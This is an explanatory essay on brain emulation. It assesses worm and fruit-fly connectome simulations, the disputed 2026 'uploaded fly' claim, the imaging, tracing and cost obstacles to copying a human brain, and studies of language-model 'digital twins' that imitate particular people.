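*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a smaller model, limited to the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with those that Randi and colleagues had measured. This is a harder test than zigzagging because the model has to match the causes of the movement as well as the movement.

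These difficulties come from a lack of data and of people to collect it, and have almost nothing to do with computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

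The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but a much cruder model of it has done better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced most of the neurons, and people spent the equivalent of 33 working years correcting the tracing.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned 127,400 of these neurons into a working simulation. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage *v* leaks back towards a resting level while incoming signals *g* push it up or down, and the signals themselves fade:

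*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*₀)

*τ* d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v*₀ is −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *τ* is 5 milliseconds. When *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets to −52 and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Each neuron it connects to then receives a jump in *g* of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if inhibitory. By these equations, one pulse through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs pulses through roughly 160 synapses at once to fire.

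The signs came from earlier software predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. The electrical values came from earlier studies of flies. The 0.275 was the only adjustable value, and the team set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-tasting neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

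The team then switched on the simulated sugar-tasting neurons. Switching on those on one side of the fly activated MN9 more strongly on the other side, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food. To check that the wiring was responsible, the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. MN9 fired in every run with the true wiring, but in one run out of 100 with the shuffled wiring.

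For a broader test, the team took 106 types of neuron in the feeding region and switched each type on with light in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but most types do not extend the proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do extend it, which is a fairer measure.

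The team tested 164 predictions, and 91 percent held. Excluding the 106-type screen, 84 percent held. Some of the successes were surprising. One group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e, was thought to attract flies to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but would not fully suppress feeding on strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way.

The model also did well on grooming, which had not been used to set the adjustable number. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed it, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both groups to activate it. The second group probably also excites three inhibitory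 neurons that cancel its effect.

The model's failures have identifiable causes. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect on the others. In a real brain, it may quieten a second neuron that was holding back a third. The model also did badly on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to work through peptides. The model doesn't include gap junctions, hunger or learning. Feeding and grooming rely on short, well-studied circuits that run from a sense organ to a movement, so we can't judge from its high accuracy on them how well it would simulate courtship or remembering where the food was.

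### The uploaded fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly that walked around a sandpit, cleaned itself and ate, next to a picture of a flickering brain. According to the announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the emulated brain's own circuits produced the behaviour. On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result a real uploaded animal. Millions of people saw the claim.

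Eon had joined the model by Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body from the Swiss university EPFL. The two worked together in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust settling on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few hand-picked neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
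4. Ready-made controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

So the brain model influenced when the simulated fly walked, but the controllers could already make it walk. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, coordinates the six legs. It has at least 15,000 neurons, and Eon simulated none of them. The flickering picture showed a separate model of the fly's visual system, which had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

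Andregg acknowledged that Eon could not trace the real motor neurons, because FlyWire had not scanned the body, and that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories. He also credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues reported the same figure, but theirs was the share of their bodiless model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits that were correct. It does not measure how much of a real fly's behavior the virtual fly reproduces, or how accurately.

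Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain mapping, called the video misleading and said fly researchers were making progress towards *eventually* understanding how circuits produce the animal's behaviour. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model hid the brain model's errors. If the controllers turn any signal into a tidy step, replacing the brain model with a random-number generator could also produce something that looks like a fly. The foundation added that the virtual world was so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

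The foundation illustrated its point about random numbers with a diagram, but the point would be easy to test. Shiu and colleagues had already shown how to do this by shuffling the connections. If a virtual fly with a shuffled brain wandered, groomed and ate about as well as Eon's, the connectome would have contributed little. If it did much worse, Eon would have much better evidence than a video that the connectome mattered. Lifelike movement does not by itself show that a connectome is responsible. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, from the American research institute Janelia, describes a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically without a connectome, under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

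Eon's technical account was much more cautious than its announcement. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after Andregg's post, called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". It compared the command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. It conceded that the team had chosen some links between brain and body by hand, and that the work did not prove structure alone could recover all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg later told a reporter that uploading comes in levels.

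That defence is too broad. If using a real connectome makes a model a partial upload, then Shiu and colleagues had partly uploaded a fly in 2024, and so had several other groups. The critics seem right to object to the word "upload". Eon did build a useful connection between two existing models, and if it had described the work that way, there would probably have been little to argue about.

### What would count as success

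The quarrel arose partly because the field has no agreed test. The table shows the two ends of each of the seven scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate brain models, and roughly where the fly model falls.

| Scale | Least detailed | Most detailed | Fly model of Shiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented | Complete, verified connectome | Measured connectome |
| Neurons included | Part of one brain area | Whole body | Just over 90 percent of the mapped brain |
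| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including non-neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Change with experience | None | Connections grow and disappear | None |
| Model of a neuron | Simple unit that does not fire pulses | Many compartments per cell | Single point that fires pulses |
| Modulating chemicals | None | Several systems that affect one another | None |
| Timing | None, or only before and after | Microseconds | Fine enough for single pulses |

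BAAIWorm simulates each neuron in far more detail but includes far fewer of the animal's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of any animal that scored highly on every scale they used.

Researchers have to test a model's accuracy separately, for example by having it predict brain activity that was not in its training data. Young zebrafish suit this test because their brains are transparent. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene and task. The team trained a model on eight of the nine kinds and tested it on the ninth. The model predicted the next moment of activity more accurately than later ones.

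A model can predict neural activity correctly and still have the causes wrong. If two neurons always become active together, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or a third may drive both, and a model with any of these arrangements will fit the recording. To find out which arrangement is right, an experimenter has to silence or stimulate a neuron and see what changes. The silencing and stimulation experiments on flies are therefore better evidence than a good match to passive recordings would have been.

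Testing every pair of neurons in a fly this way would take about 20 billion measurements. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) pointed out that only about 0.01 percent of pairs share a synapse, so testing only those would take about two million. But their shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is false for at least some pairs in the worm.

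Behaviour is the remaining test, and it matters most for capability. The Carboncopies Foundation wants to score an emulation on whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, regardless of how well it performs a task. A simulation can be capable without that match, but the match would give people better reason to trust the simulation in untested situations.

### How much detail is enough

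Nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, the candidates include gap junctions, peptides, hormones, the rules for how synapses change, and glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system.

In the worm, wiring predicted signals badly, but in the fly, wiring and transmitter signs were enough to predict a good deal of feeding and grooming. The two studies had different aims, though. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a known circuit would switch on or off.

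The worm may also be unusual. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of pulses, and peptides can diffuse quickly across its tiny body. Randi and colleagues note that larger brains might limit how far and how fast peptide signals travel. Some optimists go further and expect single neurons to matter less in larger brains, so that a rough model of each would be enough.

That is plausible for random errors, which tend to cancel out when many neurons do the same job, but much less plausible for an error that affects every neuron in the same direction. A tenth of a milligram of LSD changes how a person's whole brain works for hours while leaving its wiring in place. A model without the chemistry that LSD acts on might match the behavior of a calm, well-fed animal in every test and go wrong as soon as the animal was frightened or hungry.

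Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording the activity of a small animal's whole nervous system, mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animal, building the most detailed model possible, and then finding out which details it can do without. The zebrafish with 70,000 recorded neurons may be an early case. In September 2025 they expected its connectome in about a year, which would let researchers test a model of the fish's wiring against its own brain activity.

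## One human brain: what a copy would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly brain that the FlyWire consortium mapped. To copy a human brain, researchers would have to preserve it, slice or swell it, photograph it finely enough to show single synapses, and trace every neuron through the pictures. They would then have to label the molecules that determine what each synapse does, infer how each neuron behaves, run the resulting model, and check it against the original. Researchers have done each step on part of some brain, but nobody has yet taken any animal's whole brain through all eight.

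### Mapping the wiring

Preservation is probably the most advanced step. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, awarded a prize for preserving a pig's whole brain well enough for an electron microscope to show its synapses. The winners pumped a chemical fixative through the blood vessels and then cooled the brain until it turned glassy. Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes once blood stops flowing, so the fixative has to reach the brain at death or very soon after, and few people die at a planned time with the right equipment nearby.

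The largest piece of human brain mapped at electron-microscope resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which a team from Harvard and Google described in 2024. An electron microscope needs very thin sections, so the team cut the sample into 5,000 sections, each 30 nanometres thick. A $6 million microscope took 326 days to image them, according to Business Today's *How 1.4 Petabytes of data from a brain speck can 'mass humble' AI labs*, and the images filled 1.4 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 16,000 neurons in the sample, of which people had fully checked 104. The sample was 0.00007 percent of a brain, so at the same pace one microscope would need about a million years to image a whole one.

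In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that 20 newer, faster microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in about five years. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging one at the same rate would take 27,000 of these microscopes about ten years.

The largest mapped piece of mouse brain is also about a cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is more useful than the human sample in one way, because the MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse's visual cortex before slicing it. In 1979, an article in *Scientific American* used the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of asking for the impossible. The consortium has not fully achieved this, because it did not record every neuron, but it came close enough that people should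 be careful about what they call impossible in this field.

Expansion microscopy uses an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. A technician soaks the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls everything apart evenly until the synapses become visible. In the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, describes swelling tissue to twenty times its original size in each dimension. That multiplies the volume by 8,000, so a swollen human brain would take up nearly ten cubic metres, and technicians would have to cut the brain into slabs before swelling it. The method has produced images detailed enough to trace neurons in small pieces of mouse cortex. Faster versions have imaged entire mouse brains, but too coarsely to show the synapses.

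Storing the pictures would be a large expense, but hardly a reason to think the project impossible. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). At one byte each, they would fill 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion one-terabyte disks. The final edition of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, half the figure in their preprint. Compression can shrink such images by up to 128 times, which would leave about 10 exabytes. The laboratory could also delete each batch of pictures once it had traced the neurons in them, since the finished map takes only a few petabytes.

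Tracing is a more serious obstacle. Software follows each neuron from one picture to the next, and people correct it where it has joined two cells or broken one in half. In the fly, these corrections took 19 minutes per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 27 billion hours, or a year's work for nearly 14 million people, and human neurons are much larger and more tangled than a fly's. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that checks tracing at about 67,200 cubic microns an hour, according to Asimov Press. That is about 15,000 hours for a cubic millimetre and 18 billion for a human brain, so the work still has to become thousands of times faster. Better AI and faster computers help most at this step.

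### Molecules and the behaviour of neurons

Electron microscope pictures show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has. Expansion microscopy leaves many proteins in place, and technicians can stain them with antibodies. The American non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes", random combinations of proteins that give each neuron its own colour, so software can match the broken pieces of one cell. But neurons make these proteins from genes that researchers must add while the animal is alive. Someone who wanted a barcoded brain would presumably need gene therapy before dying.

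No one has labelled a whole mammal brain's synapses in this way, and no one knows how many kinds of molecule the labels would have to cover. Peptides alone number between 500 and 850 in a mouse brain. The worm and the fly also raised the question of how much detail is enough, but a wrong answer has worse consequences here. If technicians discover afterwards that they needed one more label, they can't add it, because they have already cut up the brain.

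As with the worm, even a complete map would show only the brain's structure, and a modeller would have to infer from it how each neuron behaves. In mice, researchers can get some of this information by recording brain activity in living animals. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that was trained on the brain activity of mice watching film clips and could then predict the responses of tens of thousands of neurons. The model covers only vision, and nobody can collect data like that from a person.

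### Why faster computers are not enough

To map a brain's synapses, technicians have to preserve it with chemicals and then slice or expand it. Nobody could survive this, so people could be copied only as they died. About 60 million people die each year. Even if all of them agreed to be scanned, copying everyone alive today would take a little over a century, until the last of today's babies had died.

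A harmless scan would have to show details 10 to 20 nanometres across in the middle of a living head. The best MRI scanners reach about a millimetre, which is at least 50,000 times too coarse. Light scatters within about a millimetre of entering the brain, and an X-ray beam strong enough to show synapses would deliver a lethal dose. Avoiding all three problems would take a new kind of instrument, which someone may yet invent but more computing power would not provide.

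Recording a living brain neuron by neuron is about as far off. The record is about a million neurons at once in a mouse, a little over 1 percent of its brain. That recording took two pictures a second, too few to capture each firing of neurons that fire up to fifty times a second. In people, doctors put electrodes into the brain only for medical reasons, and the electrodes reach a tiny part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because of physical constraints that don't apply to dead tissue. A living brain has to be measured while it works, whereas a laboratory can spend years scanning a dead one.

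One proposed approach is to learn the rules for how neurons behave from small animals such as fish, whose brains researchers can both map and record, and apply those rules to a map of a human brain. This works only if the rules also hold in people. Researchers can partly test that on tissue that surgeons remove from patients, because its neurons can survive for days in a dish, but they can't use it to observe how neurons change as a person learns a language or recovers from a divorce.

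"Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, focuses on measurement. They define a digital twin as a model of one particular person's brain that changes as new measurements arrive. As the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* explains, they propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale". It rates a model by how fine, complete and easily updated its underlying measurements are, whereas most discussions count simulated neurons. They consider a synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain far beyond what is technically or economically feasible at present. They would instead combine electron microscopy of a few small regions, statistics about cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the whole brain.

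This seems a sensible plan for medicine, but it would not copy a person. If memories depend on which synapses are strong, as most neuroscientists think, then a model that fills in its synapses from statistics would not have any particular person's memories. It could still be useful for simulating an equal population, which requires working brains but not copies of particular people. The capability argument also doesn't depend on the updates required in the review. An emulation that could learn for itself would be as capable as its original on the day of the scan, and would stay capable without them.

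MRI may not capture what makes one brain different from another. Researchers who published a study in *Nature Neuroscience* write in MedBound Times that most so-called brain twins match the real person barely better than they would with a random stranger's wiring.

Stanford University has begun the largest attempt to get more out of such scans, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them (The Transmitter, *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain*, 2026). The project will use both an MRI scanner and a helmet that picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The MRI scanner shows where activity happens but is poor at timing, while the helmet is accurate to a millisecond but poor at location (Chan, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the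 brain*, 2026). In November 2026 the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesizes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will show brain activity in more detail than either scanner can, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". This can be tested against recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains.

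There is reason to doubt that it could ever reach single synapses. The plan comes to about 140 hours per person. If a scanner measured 1.2 million points, each a cubic millimetre, once a second for all of that time, it would produce about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers, or one for every 280 synapses in the brain. Many of those numbers would nearly repeat their neighbours, and each would average over something like 16,000 neurons. Very different wirings could give the same averages, and no amount of computing could then determine which wiring the person has. If brains follow strong enough rules, the model might need far fewer numbers than there are synapses, but the rules would not include the person's own memories, such as what they had for breakfast.

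These difficulties don't count against the Stanford project, which is not trying to copy anyone's synapses. If its model predicted people's responses well, it would be a simulation but not an emulation. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Prediction is enough for capability, provided that the model predicts what people do and not only which brain areas become active.

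### Running a human-sized model

Several groups have tried to simulate large brains before anyone could measure them. The Blue Brain Project began at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005. Its aim, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, was a digital simulation of a rodent brain. In 2015 the project published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. No map of that piece of cortex existed, so software inferred most of the wiring from the shapes of the cells and some general rules. Blue Brain never simulated a whole rodent brain. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit, now offers Blue Brain's methods to other scientists, according to Mindplex's *Open Brain Institute launches digital brain research program* (2025).

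Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union publicly presented this as the main aim of its Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of about €1 billion. A year later, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the project's direction, and its managers shifted towards building tools for other researchers. The project ended in 2023 with a detailed brain atlas, a shared computing platform and computers modelled loosely on neurons, but no simulated human brain. The technology site Stuff writes that people now largely understand it to have failed. It clearly failed to deliver what Markram promised, though the atlas and the computers are real results.

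Computers have since become big enough. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that the model had 47.8 trillion synapses, reproduced some features of a resting brain's activity, and responded to visual input.

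The Fudan team estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of its own members. The model averaged about 600 synapses per neuron, between a tenth and a quarter of the real number, depending on the estimate. The run shows that a supercomputer can simulate 86 billion simple neurons at once. It provides little evidence about whether they would do what a brain does, because the detailed wiring was a guess. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Fudan, classify such models as partial counterparts of a brain.

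German scientists are preparing another whole-brain simulation on JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In *Проект станет преемником частично провалившегося Human Brain Project*, the Russian radio journalist Кулецкая says the new team has better hardware and more modest expectations than the Human Brain Project had. The team wants a tool for testing ideas about neural circuits and, later, treatments.

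The last step is to check the copy, which is again harder because the original has been destroyed. Researchers could compare the emulation with recordings made over some months before the person's death, or ask her family to talk to it. Neither test would show whether a mistake came from the scan, the tracing or the rules for neurons. Carboncopies partly addresses this in its Brain Emulation Challenge by generating artificial brains whose wiring it knows completely, giving researchers the kind of data a scan would produce, and telling them where their reconstruction went wrong. This is a good way to find errors in the method, but it can't reveal features of real brains that the makers of the artificial ones didn't know to include.

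### The price of one brain, and of everyone's

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, more than a quarter of what the United States produces in a year.

Work on mouse brains may lower the cost. In 2023, Wellcome estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million for the imaging and another $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could together do it for $100 million in about five years, or $1.43 for each of 70 million neurons. Some engineering supports this estimate, but nobody has yet combined the three on anything close to a whole brain. At $1.43 per neuron, a human brain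 would cost about $120 billion.

World output is about $115 trillion a year. The table compares it with the cost of scanning everyone and the cost of scanning 300 people whose emulations the owners could then copy and retrain.

| Cost per neuron | One brain | 300 brains | 8.3 billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (recent zebrafish rate) | $8.6 trillion | 22 years of world output | 620 million years of world output |
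| $1.43 (rate hoped for in the mouse) | $120 billion | 4 months of world output | 9 million years of world output |

Scaling up by cost per neuron probably underestimates the cost of mapping a human brain, because human neurons are bigger than a mouse's and take longer to image. Scaling by volume at the hoped-for rate gives about $270 billion. These figures cover only the map.

To scan everyone for one year's world output, the price would have to fall to about $14,000 per brain, or six million neurons per dollar. That is about nine million times cheaper than the $1.43 per neuron hoped for in the mouse. The price per neuron fell 165-fold in the forty years after the worm, and at that pace it would take about 125 more years to fall from $1.43 to the price needed. Prices don't have to follow old trends, and robots could build and run the microscopes, but scanning everyone this century isn't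 realistic without a major change.

Scanning 300 people would cost four months of world output, which governments and companies could spread over twenty years. So the cost rules out copying everyone, but a simulated population as large as humanity remains possible.

### When experts expect it

Schons says that in 2023 he found the idea of brain emulation absurd. He now finds it plausible that people reading his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report with Schons, also estimated a few decades for a human brain, and three to eight years for the brains of a zebrafish and a fly.

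A wider group of neuroscientists is much less hopeful. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed about 300 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm in about 2045, of a mouse in about 2065 and of a human in about 2125. The median respondent also gave about a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information to make an emulation at all. Around 70 percent agreed that long-term memories are mainly stored in the connections between neurons and their strengths, but did not agree on which details of those connections matter.

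Zeleznikow-Johnston also asked more than 300 American doctors how likely it was that preservation could keep enough information to revive the person one day. Their median answer was 25.5 percent, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Doctors have no special knowledge of connectomics, so the result mainly shows that they no longer find the idea ridiculous.

The optimists know the new methods best, but people tend to think the problems they choose to work on can be solved. Most of the surveyed neuroscientists don't work on emulation and may not know how fast tracing has improved. Jeff Lichtman, who led the Harvard side of the human cubic millimetre, knows the methods as well as anyone, and he still speaks of "a chasm between what we already know and what we need to know". None of the forecasts covers AI systems doing the research in much detail. Such systems could speed up the tracing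 and the modelling enormously, but the chemistry and the imaging would be no faster, and a mistake in the labels would still ruin a brain.

The two groups also disagree about animals, and that disagreement will be settled sooner. The Allen Institute's range for a fly emulation is 2029 to 2034, at least a decade before the median neuroscientist expects even a worm. Part of the gap may be because the groups define emulation differently. But if nobody has a fly emulation that other researchers accept by the end of 2034, "a few decades" for a human will look much too short.

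## Language models that imitate particular people

A researcher can crudely simulate a person without a brain scan by giving a language model some text about the person and asking it to answer a question as that person would. Companies already sell such simulations, usually called digital twins, to clients who want to test a product or a political message. One of these companies, Simile, has raised $100 million, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025).

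Digital twins are simulations rather than emulations, because nothing inside them corresponds to the person's neurons. They can succeed only by responding as the person would, and several teams have tested whether they do.

### A thousand two-hour interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues paid 1,052 Americans to talk with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their childhoods, families, jobs and political views. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a personality test, played five games for money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

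The team put each participant's whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, and told the model to imitate that person. The simulations gave the same survey answer as the participant 69 percent of the time. Participants repeated their own answers only 81 percent of the time when asked again. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

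This sounds closer to a copy than it is, because a simulation can score well without knowing anything about anyone. In 2026 the team revised the study, switching to the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and dropping 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. The revised results include some useful baselines:

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches the participant's first answer |
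|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75 percent of the participants' own consistency. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline (59.3) and the participants' consistency (79.5) a simulation closes. Demographic facts close about 5 percent of the gap, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds. So the interviews improve the model's predictions about individuals a good deal, though less than "85 percent" suggests.

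The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 across the five games. The simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29 with or without the interview, while the participants' own choices moved by 0.21 between sessions. The two-hour interview about someone's life helped the model predict their opinions, but it didn't help predict how generous they would be. The simulated players too often chose whatever earned most.

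Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Outsiders can't check how much of each prediction came from the interviews, because the interviews are private.

### Centaur

The Centaur model predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play or which of three objects was the odd one out.

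The team kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur received the instructions and a participant's choices so far, and predicted the next choice. It gave the choice the person actually made a typical probability of about 64 percent (the geometric mean, converted from the published scores). Llama without the extra training gave 56 percent, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks gave 57 percent. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the experimenters replaced a task's spaceships with magic carpets, and when they added a third slot machine to a task that had two.

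Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who was not involved, told The New York Times that no earlier model could do all these types of task just as a human subject does (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*). However, *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested it and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

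Someone who hears twenty random digits soon forgets most of them, but a language model still has all twenty in its input. It can learn from examples to make human mistakes, but nothing in its design forces it to make them in situations the examples don't cover. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports a similar criticism from researchers at Zhejiang University, who suspect that Centaur mainly memorised patterns in its training experiments.

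*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's behaviour doesn't show that a model shares the mechanisms that cause it. That criticism is right, but it matters more to psychology than to the argument about capability, which doesn't require the machine to work like a person inside. Centaur's implausible behaviour matters to both, because it means the model matches people over a narrower range of inputs than its test scores suggest.

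Centaur also doesn't model any particular person. Its only information about a new participant is that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. When Peng and colleagues used it to build twins of individuals, it did worse than an ordinary GPT model, though they note that the older Llama model it is built on, or the format of their questions, may explain the result.

### Twins that face new questions

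*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins. More than 2,000 Americans each spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, spending and background. A language model given these answers predicted their responses to further questions with 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. But many of the further questions came from famous experiments that were probably described in the model's training data.

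To avoid this problem, Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or accept an algorithm's hiring decisions, and asked the twins the same questions. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, with distance measured as a fraction of the answer scale. For each outcome, they also checked whether the people who gave high answers had twins that gave high answers.

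| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins given 500 of a person's answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 demographic facts. The additional answers raised the correlation to 0.20, but this still means a twin's answer accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

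Two sets of simulated twins can be equally accurate but differ in how well their answers correlate with those of the people they imitate. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each is wrong by one point, and their answers don't show which person feels less in control. If the twins answer 3 and 5 instead, each is still wrong by one point, but their answers correctly show that the second person feels less in control.

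Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they compared each person's answers across many questions. Nearly everyone rates certain things higher than others, so a simulation can get a high correlation this way by knowing what people in general think. Correlating across people, one question at a time, removes this advantage.

The twins were not much better at describing the whole group. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people chosen at random would be about as accurate. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. The twins also showed the "default effect", in which people keep the option already selected for them, in a famous experiment but not in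 a newly designed one. Their answers may have come from descriptions of the famous experiment in the model's training data.

Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do noticeably better on these studies, and the best set-up reached a correlation of 0.23. Yet in the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, simulations with both interview and survey data agreed with their own participant 73 percent of the time, and with a simulation that had no personal information only 64 percent of the time. In the work of Peng and colleagues, by contrast, the twins resembled the generic model more than the person. A better model may explain part of the difference. The questions probably explain part of it too, since Park's simulations answered a survey after seeing many of the person's other answers to it, while Peng's twins were asked about new topics.

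### Polls and experiments in 2026

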